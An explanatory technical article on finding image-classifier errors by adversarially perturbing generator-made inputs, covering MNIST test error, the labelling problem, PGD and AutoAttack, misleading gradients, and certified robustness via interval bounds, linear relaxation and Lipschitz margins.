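# Adversarial perturbation of generated inputs as a method for finding classifier errors

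## What a classifier error is and how errors are looked for

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually test a classifier by running it on labelled pictures that they kept out of training and counting the mistakes. Adversarial perturbation of generated inputs is another way to look for mistakes. A second model generates new pictures, and a search then makes small changes to each one to find a version that the classifier labels wrongly. This method might find errors that the usual test misses. It is hard to establish whether it does, partly because nobody has checked the correct label for a newly generated picture.

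A convenient running example is MNIST, a 1994 dataset of handwritten digits. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28-by-28 grid of grey pixels showing one digit from 0 to 9. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that people can read essentially all of them, and reproduces a 1999 leaderboard on which a plain linear classifier got 12.0% of the test digits wrong. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000, so *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the benchmark as essentially solved. This makes MNIST useful for examining what a near-perfect test score leaves out.

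### Errors and true labels

A classifier makes an error on an image x when f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the label the classifier gives and O(x) is the correct label. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) define a failing test this way in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers call O the oracle, and in practice it stands for the judgement of people looking at the image.

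Some images have no correct label. An MNIST classifier has only ten labels to choose from, so it will call a smudge a 3 or a 7, and neither is an error in any useful sense. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the oracle return an eleventh answer, a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. Other images leave people undecided. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) gives human judges an "Unsure" option and reports how often they choose it, which is a sensible precaution when looking for errors among odd-looking images.

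### What held-out test data measures

Held-out test data is a set of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate the error rate. The estimate is an average over the n images in the set:

measured error = (number of test images with f(x) ≠ O(x)) / n

The average error on the test images estimates the expected error, which is the probability that f(X) ≠ O(X) for a new image X from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the average can be used this way only if the test images are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

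MNIST meets these conditions fairly well. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate that an error rate near 1% on 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way. They also checked whether 25 years of publications on the same test images had made the estimate unreliable. The makers of MNIST had prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, so Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original scans. A version of LeNet-5, an early neural network for digits, got 0.82% of the official images wrong and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. The ranking of different classifiers barely changed. The official error rate was therefore slightly low but still a decent estimate of the expected error.

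A classifier can have a low expected error and still have many faults that each affect only rare inputs. Suppose that one way of writing a 7 turns up once in 100,000 digits, and that the classifier always reads it as a 2. A random set of 10,000 images will contain no such 7 about nine times in ten. Even if the expected error could be measured perfectly, this fault would add only 0.001 percentage points to it.

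Accuracy falls further on images from another source. The makers of MNIST centred every digit before releasing the dataset, so the official test set contains no digits far off centre. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test digits, including blur, fog, rotation and shifts of position. An ordinary network classified 99.22% of the clean digits correctly, but averaged 91.21% over the benchmark and 56.33% on the shifted digits. Most of its mistakes were on images that a person reads easily, so these were errors in the sense defined above.

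Text classifiers show the same weakness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models, and scores them by the chance that a random malicious prompt ranks above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the collections it had trained on, but 0.912 on prompts from a collection absent from training. More held-out data from the training collections would not have exposed this difference. A large enough sample does eventually catch rare inputs, though collecting it takes more work.

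### The labelling problem

If held-out data runs short, a computer can generate unlimited new test images, but each is useful as a test only if somebody knows its correct label. Software engineers faced this difficulty long before neural networks. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use the name "test oracle problem" for the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. For classifiers, Dunn and colleagues point out that anyone who had a program that computed O would not need to train f.

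One way to establish the correct label for an image is to ask people. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" button for images that were not digits. On ordinary MNIST images, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time. This is about as accurate as a labelling method can be, but it requires five judgements per image, so an automatic search cannot use it to check each of thousands of candidates.

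A method that takes less work is to start from an image whose label people have already checked, change it very little, and assume that the label still applies. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common way around the oracle problem. The remaining method is to use a conditional generator, which takes a label as part of its input. A tester can ask for a 7, receive a new image, and treat 7 as the correct answer. Both methods replace a human judgement with an assumption that can be wrong.

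### Staying close: norm-bounded perturbations

"Very little" needs a definition. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixels, with grey levels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two measures of its size are in common use:

- the l2 norm, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the l-infinity norm, max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

An image of four pixels is enough to show how they differ.

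| Image | Pixel values | l2 size of the change | l-infinity size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | – | – |
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 | √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel moves by 0.2 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 | √0.04 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two altered images are equally far from the original in l2, but an l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the one in which every pixel changes slightly. The two measures differ much more on a full MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l2 distance of 2.8 and an l-infinity distance of 0.1, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under either norm.

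A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an input whose size, under a chosen norm, is at most a fixed limit ε. The tester picks ε and then searches for a perturbation within that limit that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, typically using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and brings the perturbation back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

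Whether a perturbed image keeps its original label depends on ε. To show that the label can change, Tramèr and colleagues built images that stay within the limit around an MNIST digit but look like a different digit. With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, their automated method changed people's answers in 21% of cases and manual editing did so in 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. These images were made specifically to change the label, whereas a search designed only to fool the classifier isn't aimed at turning a 3 into a convincing 5. But at 0.4 the label can't safely be assumed to stay the same, and a classifier that gives the same answer for every image within the limit will sometimes be wrong because the correct answer has changed.

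A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. It does not cover inputs beyond that distance or prove that the label is correct.

Requiring closeness also limits which errors a tester can find, even when the label stays correct, because every error found lies near an image that somebody already had. Song and colleagues use the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for any image that people label correctly and the classifier does not, however far it is from known data. Errors near labelled test images are a subset of these, and the 7 in unfamiliar handwriting may well fall outside that subset.

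### Drawing new images: generators and the data manifold

A generator is a model that turns random numbers, and usually a requested label, into a new input. The random numbers make up the latent vector, which determines what the generator draws. With the label fixed at 7, one vector might give an upright 7 with a thin stroke and another a slanted 7 with a thick one. The requested label is the intended label of the result. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares the main designs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that draws images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training image into a latent vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. After training,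 the decoder can also draw from vectors that no training image produced. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a picture. For MNIST, the paper used latent vectors of 100 numbers with the GAN, 400 with the VAE and 16,384 with the diffusion model. The GAN took 0.7 milliseconds to draw a digit and the diffusion model almost a second.

With 256 grey levels and 784 pixels, there are roughly 10 to the power 1,888 possible MNIST-sized images, and nearly all of them look like static. The data manifold is the thin region of this space that realistic inputs occupy. Slanting a 7 a little moves the image along the manifold, while scattering faint grey specks over the background moves it off. A GAN with 100 latent numbers can vary its output in at most 100 independent directions out of 784, and training tries to fit the resulting surface to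 the manifold. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) looks for new tests this way, using a VAE to interpolate between known examples. A pixel perturbation can change an image in any of the 784 directions and will generally move it off the surface, though the result may still be perfectly legible. Tramèr and colleagues note that people can agree on the label of many images that would never appear in the dataset.

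Requesting a label works only as well as the generator produces images that match it. Maryam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure: the image may not be a digit at all, or it may be a clear digit of the wrong class. In one of their MNIST tests, a search over the latent vectors of a GAN produced 96 images that the classifier appeared to get wrong. Human assessors agreed that 67 were digits, but only 42 of the 67 still showed the intended digit. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) pushed generated digits towards the point where the classifier changes its answer, and people accepted between 44% and 80% of the results as valid, depending on the settings. Each percentage is based on about 25 images, so the differences between settings matter less than the general level.

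Such figures describe images that a search selected because the classifier disagreed with their intended labels, and this selection raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of digits and a generator draws the wrong digit for 1% of requests. Among 10,000 generated images, there will be about 100 real errors and about 100 false alarms, in which the classifier read the image correctly but the intended label was wrong. About half of the apparent errors are therefore spurious, even though the generator is right 99% of the time. With the same generator, a more accurate classifier would make that share larger.

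When a tester perturbs generated inputs, a generator supplies a new image with an intended label, and a norm limit keeps the altered image close enough to the original for that label to still apply. An error is real only if the generator drew what the tester requested and the perturbation left it recognisable. Finding the error is also of little use if ordinary testing would have exposed the same fault. Testers can run the same search around held-out images, whose labels people have already checked, so the evidence has to show whether perturbing generated inputs finds errors that held-out data would miss.

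## How generated images are made, perturbed and scored

An error rate on perturbed generated images is hard to interpret on its own. Images from a new source can be harder to classify than held-out ones, some intended labels are wrong, and an attack would raise the error rate on almost any set of images. Measuring how much each factor contributes requires four error rates, all measured with the same classifier and attack settings.

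### The procedure

The tester chooses a classifier f, a generator g that accepts a requested label, a norm and a limit ε. For each image, the tester then does the following:

1. Draw a label y, for instance by picking one of the ten digits at random, and a latent vector z, usually from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the vector).
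2. Generate the image x = g(z, y). The intended label y now serves as the correct answer.
3. Record the clean prediction, f(x).
4. Run PGD to search for an image x′ within distance ε of x that the classifier does not label y.
5. Record the attacked prediction, f(x′).
6. Count a clean error if f(x) ≠ y. Count an attacked error if f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ≠ y.

Dividing each count by the number of images gives the clean error and the attacked error. The latent vector stays fixed during step 4. Song and colleagues also tried a search that varies the latent vector and the pixel noise together.

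Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a full-scale test of this kind in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They trained a GAN on MNIST and used it to generate 60,000 digits for training classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. They also generated test photographs in ten classes with BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet photographs. They attacked the images with 100-step PGD under l2 limits of 1, 2 and 3. Their classifiers were also trained on generated images, so the training and test images came from the same source. When a classifier is trained only on real digits, its error on generated digits also reflects the change of source.

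### One step of PGD

PGD increases a loss, usually the cross-entropy L = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows as p falls. Its gradient, ∇L, measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update for an l-infinity limit:

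x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by α. The projection Π then sets each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

Under an l2 limit, the step follows the gradient scaled to length α:

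x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₂ ]

If the total change from the original image is now longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. It also keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

The four-pixel image used earlier to compare the norms, with values 0.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, can serve again. Suppose that its intended label is 7 and that a linear classifier computes the score

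s = −2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ − 2

and answers 7 if s is positive and 1 otherwise. The original image scores 0.4, so the classifier is right. It gives the label 7 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60, and the gradient of the loss comes to (0.80, −0.40, 0.40, −0.80). To raise the loss, the first and third pixels should get brighter and the other two darker. With ε = 0.1 and a deliberately large step of 0.15, one update goes as follows.

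| Stage | Pixel values | Score s | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.00, 0.90, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.4 | 7 |
| After the step | 0.15, 0.75, 0.25, 0.65 | −0.5 | 1 |
| After the projection | 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.70 | −0.2 | 1 |

The projected image is within the limit and the classifier gets it wrong, so it counts as an attacked error. Under an l2 limit of 0.2, the best perturbation changes the pixels by 0.126, −0.063, 0.063 and −0.126, which lowers the score to −0.23.

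One step is enough here because the gradient of a linear classifier points in the same direction everywhere. The gradient of a neural network changes with the input, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. They started from a random point within ε of the original image, and in their stronger attacks they repeated the search from 20 such points.

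### Four error rates

The procedure gives two rates when run on generated images, and two more when we skip steps 1 and 2 and start from held-out images with their checked labels. The figures in this table are invented, with 10,000 images in each row.

| Source of images | Clean error | Attacked error | Rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 100 (1.0%) | 900 (9.0%) | 8.0 points |
| Generated | 180 (1.8%) | 1,250 (12.5%) | 10.7 points |
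| Generated minus held-out | 0.8 points | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |

The error rate on attacked generated images is 12.5%, which is 11.5 points above the ordinary test error of 1.0%. Most of that difference doesn't depend on the generated images, since running the same attack on held-out images adds 8.0 points. Using generated images without the attack adds 0.8. The remaining 2.7 points appear only when the two are combined, because correctly classified generated images are more likely than correctly classified held-out ones to have an error nearby.

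For someone who already attacks held-out images, the relevant comparison is between the error rates under attack, which are 12.5% on generated images and 9.0% on held-out ones. The 3.5-point difference does not establish that the generated images expose new faults, since the same fault may occur more often among them. Equal rates wouldn't rule out new faults either.

Published success rates do not all use the same denominator. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing classifiers under attack, notes that papers differ on whether an attack can count as a success if the classifier already got the original image wrong. In the invented example, the attack caused errors on 1,070 of the 9,820 correctly classified generated images, a success rate of 10.9%. The attacked error is 12.5% because it also counts the 180 images that the classifier got wrong before the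 attack, and is measured over all 10,000 images.

### Wrong labels and chance

Suppose that 50 of the 180 clean errors on generated images are false alarms, in which the generator drew the wrong digit and the classifier read it correctly. The true clean error rate is then 1.3% instead of 1.8%, which removes more than half of the 0.8-point difference from the held-out images. The attacked error rate of 12.5% is also too high, but by at most 0.5 points, and by less if the attack could have fooled the classifier on some of those 50 images anyway. Wrong labels therefore inflate the clean rate proportionally more than the attacked rate. Very occasionally, they hide an error because the classifier misreads an image as the digit the tester requested.

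A perturbation that changes the digit also makes the label y wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by defining the error under attack with the correct label of the perturbed image, f*(x′). In practice, nobody has labelled x′, so the tester uses y and relies on a small ε to keep the digit the same.

Chance matters too, because another 10,000 draws would give a slightly different rate. For a measured rate p on n independent images, an approximate 95% margin is

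1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.125 and n = 10,000, the margin of error is ±0.65 percentage points. For the 9.0% rate on held-out images, it is ±0.56 points. The margin for the difference between the two rates is √(0.65² + 0.56²), or about 0.9 points, so the 3.5-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 images of each kind, the margin would be 2.7 points and the same difference would be barely distinguishable from zero.

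Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements ten times, so their results can be used to check the formula. One of their classifiers kept 83.5% accuracy on generated digits at an l2 limit of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across the trials. Without the factor of 1.96, the formula predicts 0.37 points.

Generating a million images instead of 10,000 would cut the margin of error for the generated images to a tenth of its size and require no new labelling. It would not correct for wrong intended labels, which add the same amount to the error rate regardless of the number of images. It also would not shrink the margin of error for the held-out images.

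### Weak attacks

PGD can miss an error that exists near an image. If the labels are right, the attacked error is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that have an error within ε, and how far it falls short depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with increasing effort, at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. The network had been adversarially trained, meaning that it learned from PGD-perturbed versions of the training images instead of the originals.

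| Attack | Attacked error |
|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 1.2% |
| One gradient step | 4.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 starting point | 6.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 starting point | 8.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starting points | 9.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starting points | 10.7% |

The 40-step attack with one start missed more than a third of the errors that the strongest attack found. Part of the reason may be that 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while a pixel that starts at one end of the permitted range may have to move 0.6 to reach the other.

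Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they tested, but it assumes that the gradient gives useful directions.

### When gradients mislead

Multiplying every number in the linear classifier above by 1,000 raises its score for the original image from 0.4 to 400 but doesn't change its answer to any possible image. Its probability for the label 7 then differs from 1 by about 10 to the power −174. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the computed gradient is zero and a PGD search that starts from the original image never moves. The search finds no error, although the classifier still mislabels the image with pixels 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and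 0.7.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published network that classified CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's error was 18.7% on clean images, 20.3% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, and 58.8% under an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Dividing the scores by a constant was also enough to make PGD work far better.

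Vanishing gradients are one of three gradient problems described in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). A gradient can also be missing or incorrect because an operation in the classifier has no useful derivative. If a classifier rounds each pixel to black or white before reading it, tiny changes usually have no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Finally, a classifier that transforms its input at random gives a different gradient each time, so a gradient computed only once can point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences (methods meant to make classifiers harder to attack) from one 2018 conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to such problems. Attacks that worked around these problems defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. To handle rounding, for example, the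 attack runs the classifier as normal but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were a smooth function.

They also give five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack: (1) a single large step does better than many small ones, (2) an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access, (3) random sampling within the limit finds errors that PGD missed, (4) raising ε does not raise the error rate, and (5) the error rate stays below 100% even with no limit. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a classifier that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients.

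### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. The step size starts at 2ε. At set points, Auto-PGD halves it and returns to the best image found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving.

- The first attack runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
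- The second runs Auto-PGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier per image.

An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

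−(score of y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the loss keeps its value and its gradient doesn't vanish.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, and for 48 of them it found a higher attacked error than the original papers had reported. The increase was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave an attacked error of 10.5%, while the second attack gave 100%. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack found at least as many errors as any of the gradient-based attacks. One of the nine was Mądry and colleagues' own network, on which AutoAttack as a whole reached an attacked error of 11.5%. PGD alone is therefore a doubtful choice for digits under an l-infinity limit.

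Gradients seem to cause less trouble under l2 limits. On the six networks trained for l2 perturbations, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within 3.2 points of the full AutoAttack result. This is mildly reassuring about Zhang and colleagues' measurements, which used l2 limits and PGD alone. But some of their classifiers were trained with a method called TRADES, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES can produce misleading gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

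### What evaluators recommend now

The 2019 guide is still the usual starting point. Its checklist includes adapting the attack to the particular classifier, trying at least one attack that needs no gradients, and checking that doubling the number of steps finds no more errors. It also includes scoring each image by the worst result over all the attacks, as AutoAttack does. According to the guide, following the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

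More recent work mostly follows this advice by using AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, cites the guide and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images at several values of ε. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that attacks such as PGD maximise a substitute for the error, which makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Targeting several wrong labels in turn tends to give a more accurate estimate of robustness.

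PGD still misses some errors that AutoAttack finds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. For the weakest classifier, the error rate under attack was 53.5% with 100-step PGD and 57.8% with AutoAttack. For the strongest, the rates were 36.1% and 37.7%. Each rate for the weakest classifier has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, but because both attacks used the same images, chance differences in which images were chosen largely cancel out of the comparison.

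The attack software also needs checking. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks against nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. The same Auto-PGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Cinà and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same number of passes through the network, keeping the best perturbation found instead of the last one, and plotting error against ε, since results at a single ε can be unrepresentative.

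In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider robustness to small perturbations still largely unsolved and think that many evaluations lack rigour. For image classifiers, they say, the evaluator only has to make sure that the gradient is smooth and that following it leads to errors. When comparing generated with held-out images, this has to hold for both kinds. If the attack gets stuck more often on one kind, the difference in errors under attack partly reflects the attack.

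### Choosing which images to draw

The generated rates also depend on which latent vectors the tester draws. Many image generators offer truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards typical values. In the StyleGAN family, the generator first converts z into an intermediate vector w, and Merabishvili and colleagues give the formula for truncating it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average vector and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 every vector moves halfway to the average. Lower values typically make images more realistic and the classifier more confident, but also make the images more alike. The tester can choose to apply truncation only to the layers that control coarse structure, leaving fine detail as it was.

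This loss of variety can make a test miss rare errors. Suppose that one direction in the latent space controls a digit's slant, that the slant follows a bell curve, and that the classifier fails on digits more than three standard deviations from the average slant. Among 10,000 images generated without truncation, about 27 will slant that far. At ψ = 0.5, a digit's original slant must be more than six standard deviations from the average to end up beyond three, which happens about twice in a billion draws. A test of 10,000 truncated images would therefore almost certainly miss the fault.

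Truncation can also lower the error rate in a useful way, by making images more realistic and so more likely to match their intended labels. If the clean error falls at low ψ, the cause could be fewer wrong labels, fewer difficult images or both, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

BigGAN's developers usually cut off the extreme values of the latent vector z. Zhang and colleagues replaced this truncated distribution with the full normal one, which produces unusual images more often. Reznik and colleagues, who search for latent vectors instead of drawing them at random, cap the vector's length at 11.5. A random vector of 128 standard normal numbers has a length of about 11.3 on average, so the cap keeps the search from going far outside the range BigGAN was trained on.

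Some testers also discard images after generating them. Merabishvili and colleagues start only from images that the classifier labels as intended, with enough confidence and a clear margin over the next label. This suits their search for the point where the label changes, but it removes every clean error, so the clean error rate on the remaining images would be zero even for a poor classifier.

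## Why certification limits the errors a bounded attack can find

PGD can miss errors, so an image may still have one nearby even if the search fails. A certificate rules out any change of label within its stated distance, whatever attack the tester uses. Networks with certificates therefore tend to have low error rates on perturbed images, generated or real.

### Clean, attacked and certified error

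The certified error is the share of images that the classifier either gets wrong or has no certificate for. For the same images, labels, norm and ε,

clean error ≤ attacked error ≤ certified error

The first inequality holds because attacked error includes every clean error by definition. For the second, take any image x with label y that counts as an attacked error. If f(x) ≠ y, it also counts as a certified error. If f(x) = y, the attack must have found some x′ within ε for which f(x′) ≠ y. The prediction then changes within ε, so x has no valid certificate and counts as a certified error.

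The inequalities hold whether or not y is the correct label, so they also apply to the intended labels of generated images, including the wrong ones, provided that all three rates use the same labels.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reported all three rates for MNIST under an l-infinity limit of 0.1. Later methods have better results, but these figures illustrate the inequalities well.

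| Training | Clean error | One gradient step | PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| For certificates | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

No attack within this limit can raise the second network's error on these test images above 5.82%, so an attack can add at most 4.02 points to the clean error. The 1.71-point gap between the PGD error and the certified error comes from 171 images for which PGD found no error and the method could not prove that none exists.

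The certified error of the ordinary network is uninformative because the method certified none of the images, even though PGD failed to fool the network on 18% of them. Certificates are usually useful only when developers train the network to be certifiable.

PGD may miss an error on an image that has no certificate. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8 and the same limit of 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no error, but an exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classified as a 2.

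### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute a certificate is to work out the range of values that each part of the network can take. A classifier with two pixels and two neurons is enough to show how. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

a₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero, giving h₁ = max(a₁, 0) and h₂ = max(a₂, 0). The final score is

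s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1

and the classifier answers 7 if s is positive and 1 otherwise. For an image with pixels 0.6 and 0.4, a₁ is 0.5, a₂ is 0.1 and s is 0.3, so the answer is 7.

With an l-infinity limit of 0.1, x₁ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

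new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. All the weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so both neurons have a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Then a₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. Applying the ReLU to the ends of each range leaves h₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The score can't be lower than 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1. That is negative, so the method gives no certificate.

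No perturbation within the limit changes the answer. The lowest score of any permitted image is 0.1. The interval bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No image can have both, because the first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7.

Computing interval bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so Gowal and colleagues could do it at every training step. They trained the network to lower the worst loss the bounds allow, raising ε gradually from zero. Training this way made the bounds fairly tight. On MNIST, it cut the best certified error for a single network from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds remain at the core of all the recent leading methods for training certified networks, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

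### Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation

Wong and Kolter get tighter bounds by keeping track of how the neurons depend on the same pixels. The ReLU makes this difficult because it is not linear. If a neuron's range is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the output is zero. The remaining case is a range from some ℓ below zero to some u above it. For such a neuron, Wong and Kolter replace the exact rule h = max(a, 0) with three linear conditions:

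h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

On a graph of h against a, these conditions enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. The triangle also includes combinations of a and h that the network can't produce, so the lowest score over the triangle is at or below the true lowest score. If the lowest score over the triangle is positive, the certificate is valid.

In the example, only the second neuron needs this treatment. With ℓ = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the third condition becomes h₂ ≤ 0.75(a₂ + 0.1). Substituting it into the score gives

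s ≥ a₁ − 0.75(a₂ + 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.6

The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. This is enough for a certificate.

| Method | Lowest score it allows | Certificate at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.10 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | Yes |
| True minimum | 0.10 | – |

In a real network, finding the lowest score over all the triangles is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Solving one for every image and every wrong label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter work with the dual problem, for which any permitted solution gives a valid lower bound. They compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. They also searched for the largest ε at which each test digit still has a certificate. For correctly classified digits, this ε was about 0.007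 with ordinary training and about 0.1 after training for certificates at ε = 0.1.

### Lipschitz margins

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use this property to certify images under the l2 norm. Let F(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible labels, and let M be the margin between the highest score and the next highest. If F is L-Lipschitz, the label can't change within a radius of

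M / (√2 · L)

A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The difference between two scores therefore changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, and the worst case is when one score falls as much as the other rises. The winning label stays ahead as long as this bound is less than M.

Multiplying the constants of the layers together gives an upper bound on L. In the two-pixel example, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2, the ReLU doesn't stretch them, and the last layer contributes another √2, so the score s changes by at most twice the l2 size of the perturbation. Because s is already the margin between the two answers, the formula doesn't need another √2, and the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. The radius is exact in this case, since the image with pixels 0.6 and 0.25 has a score of zero.

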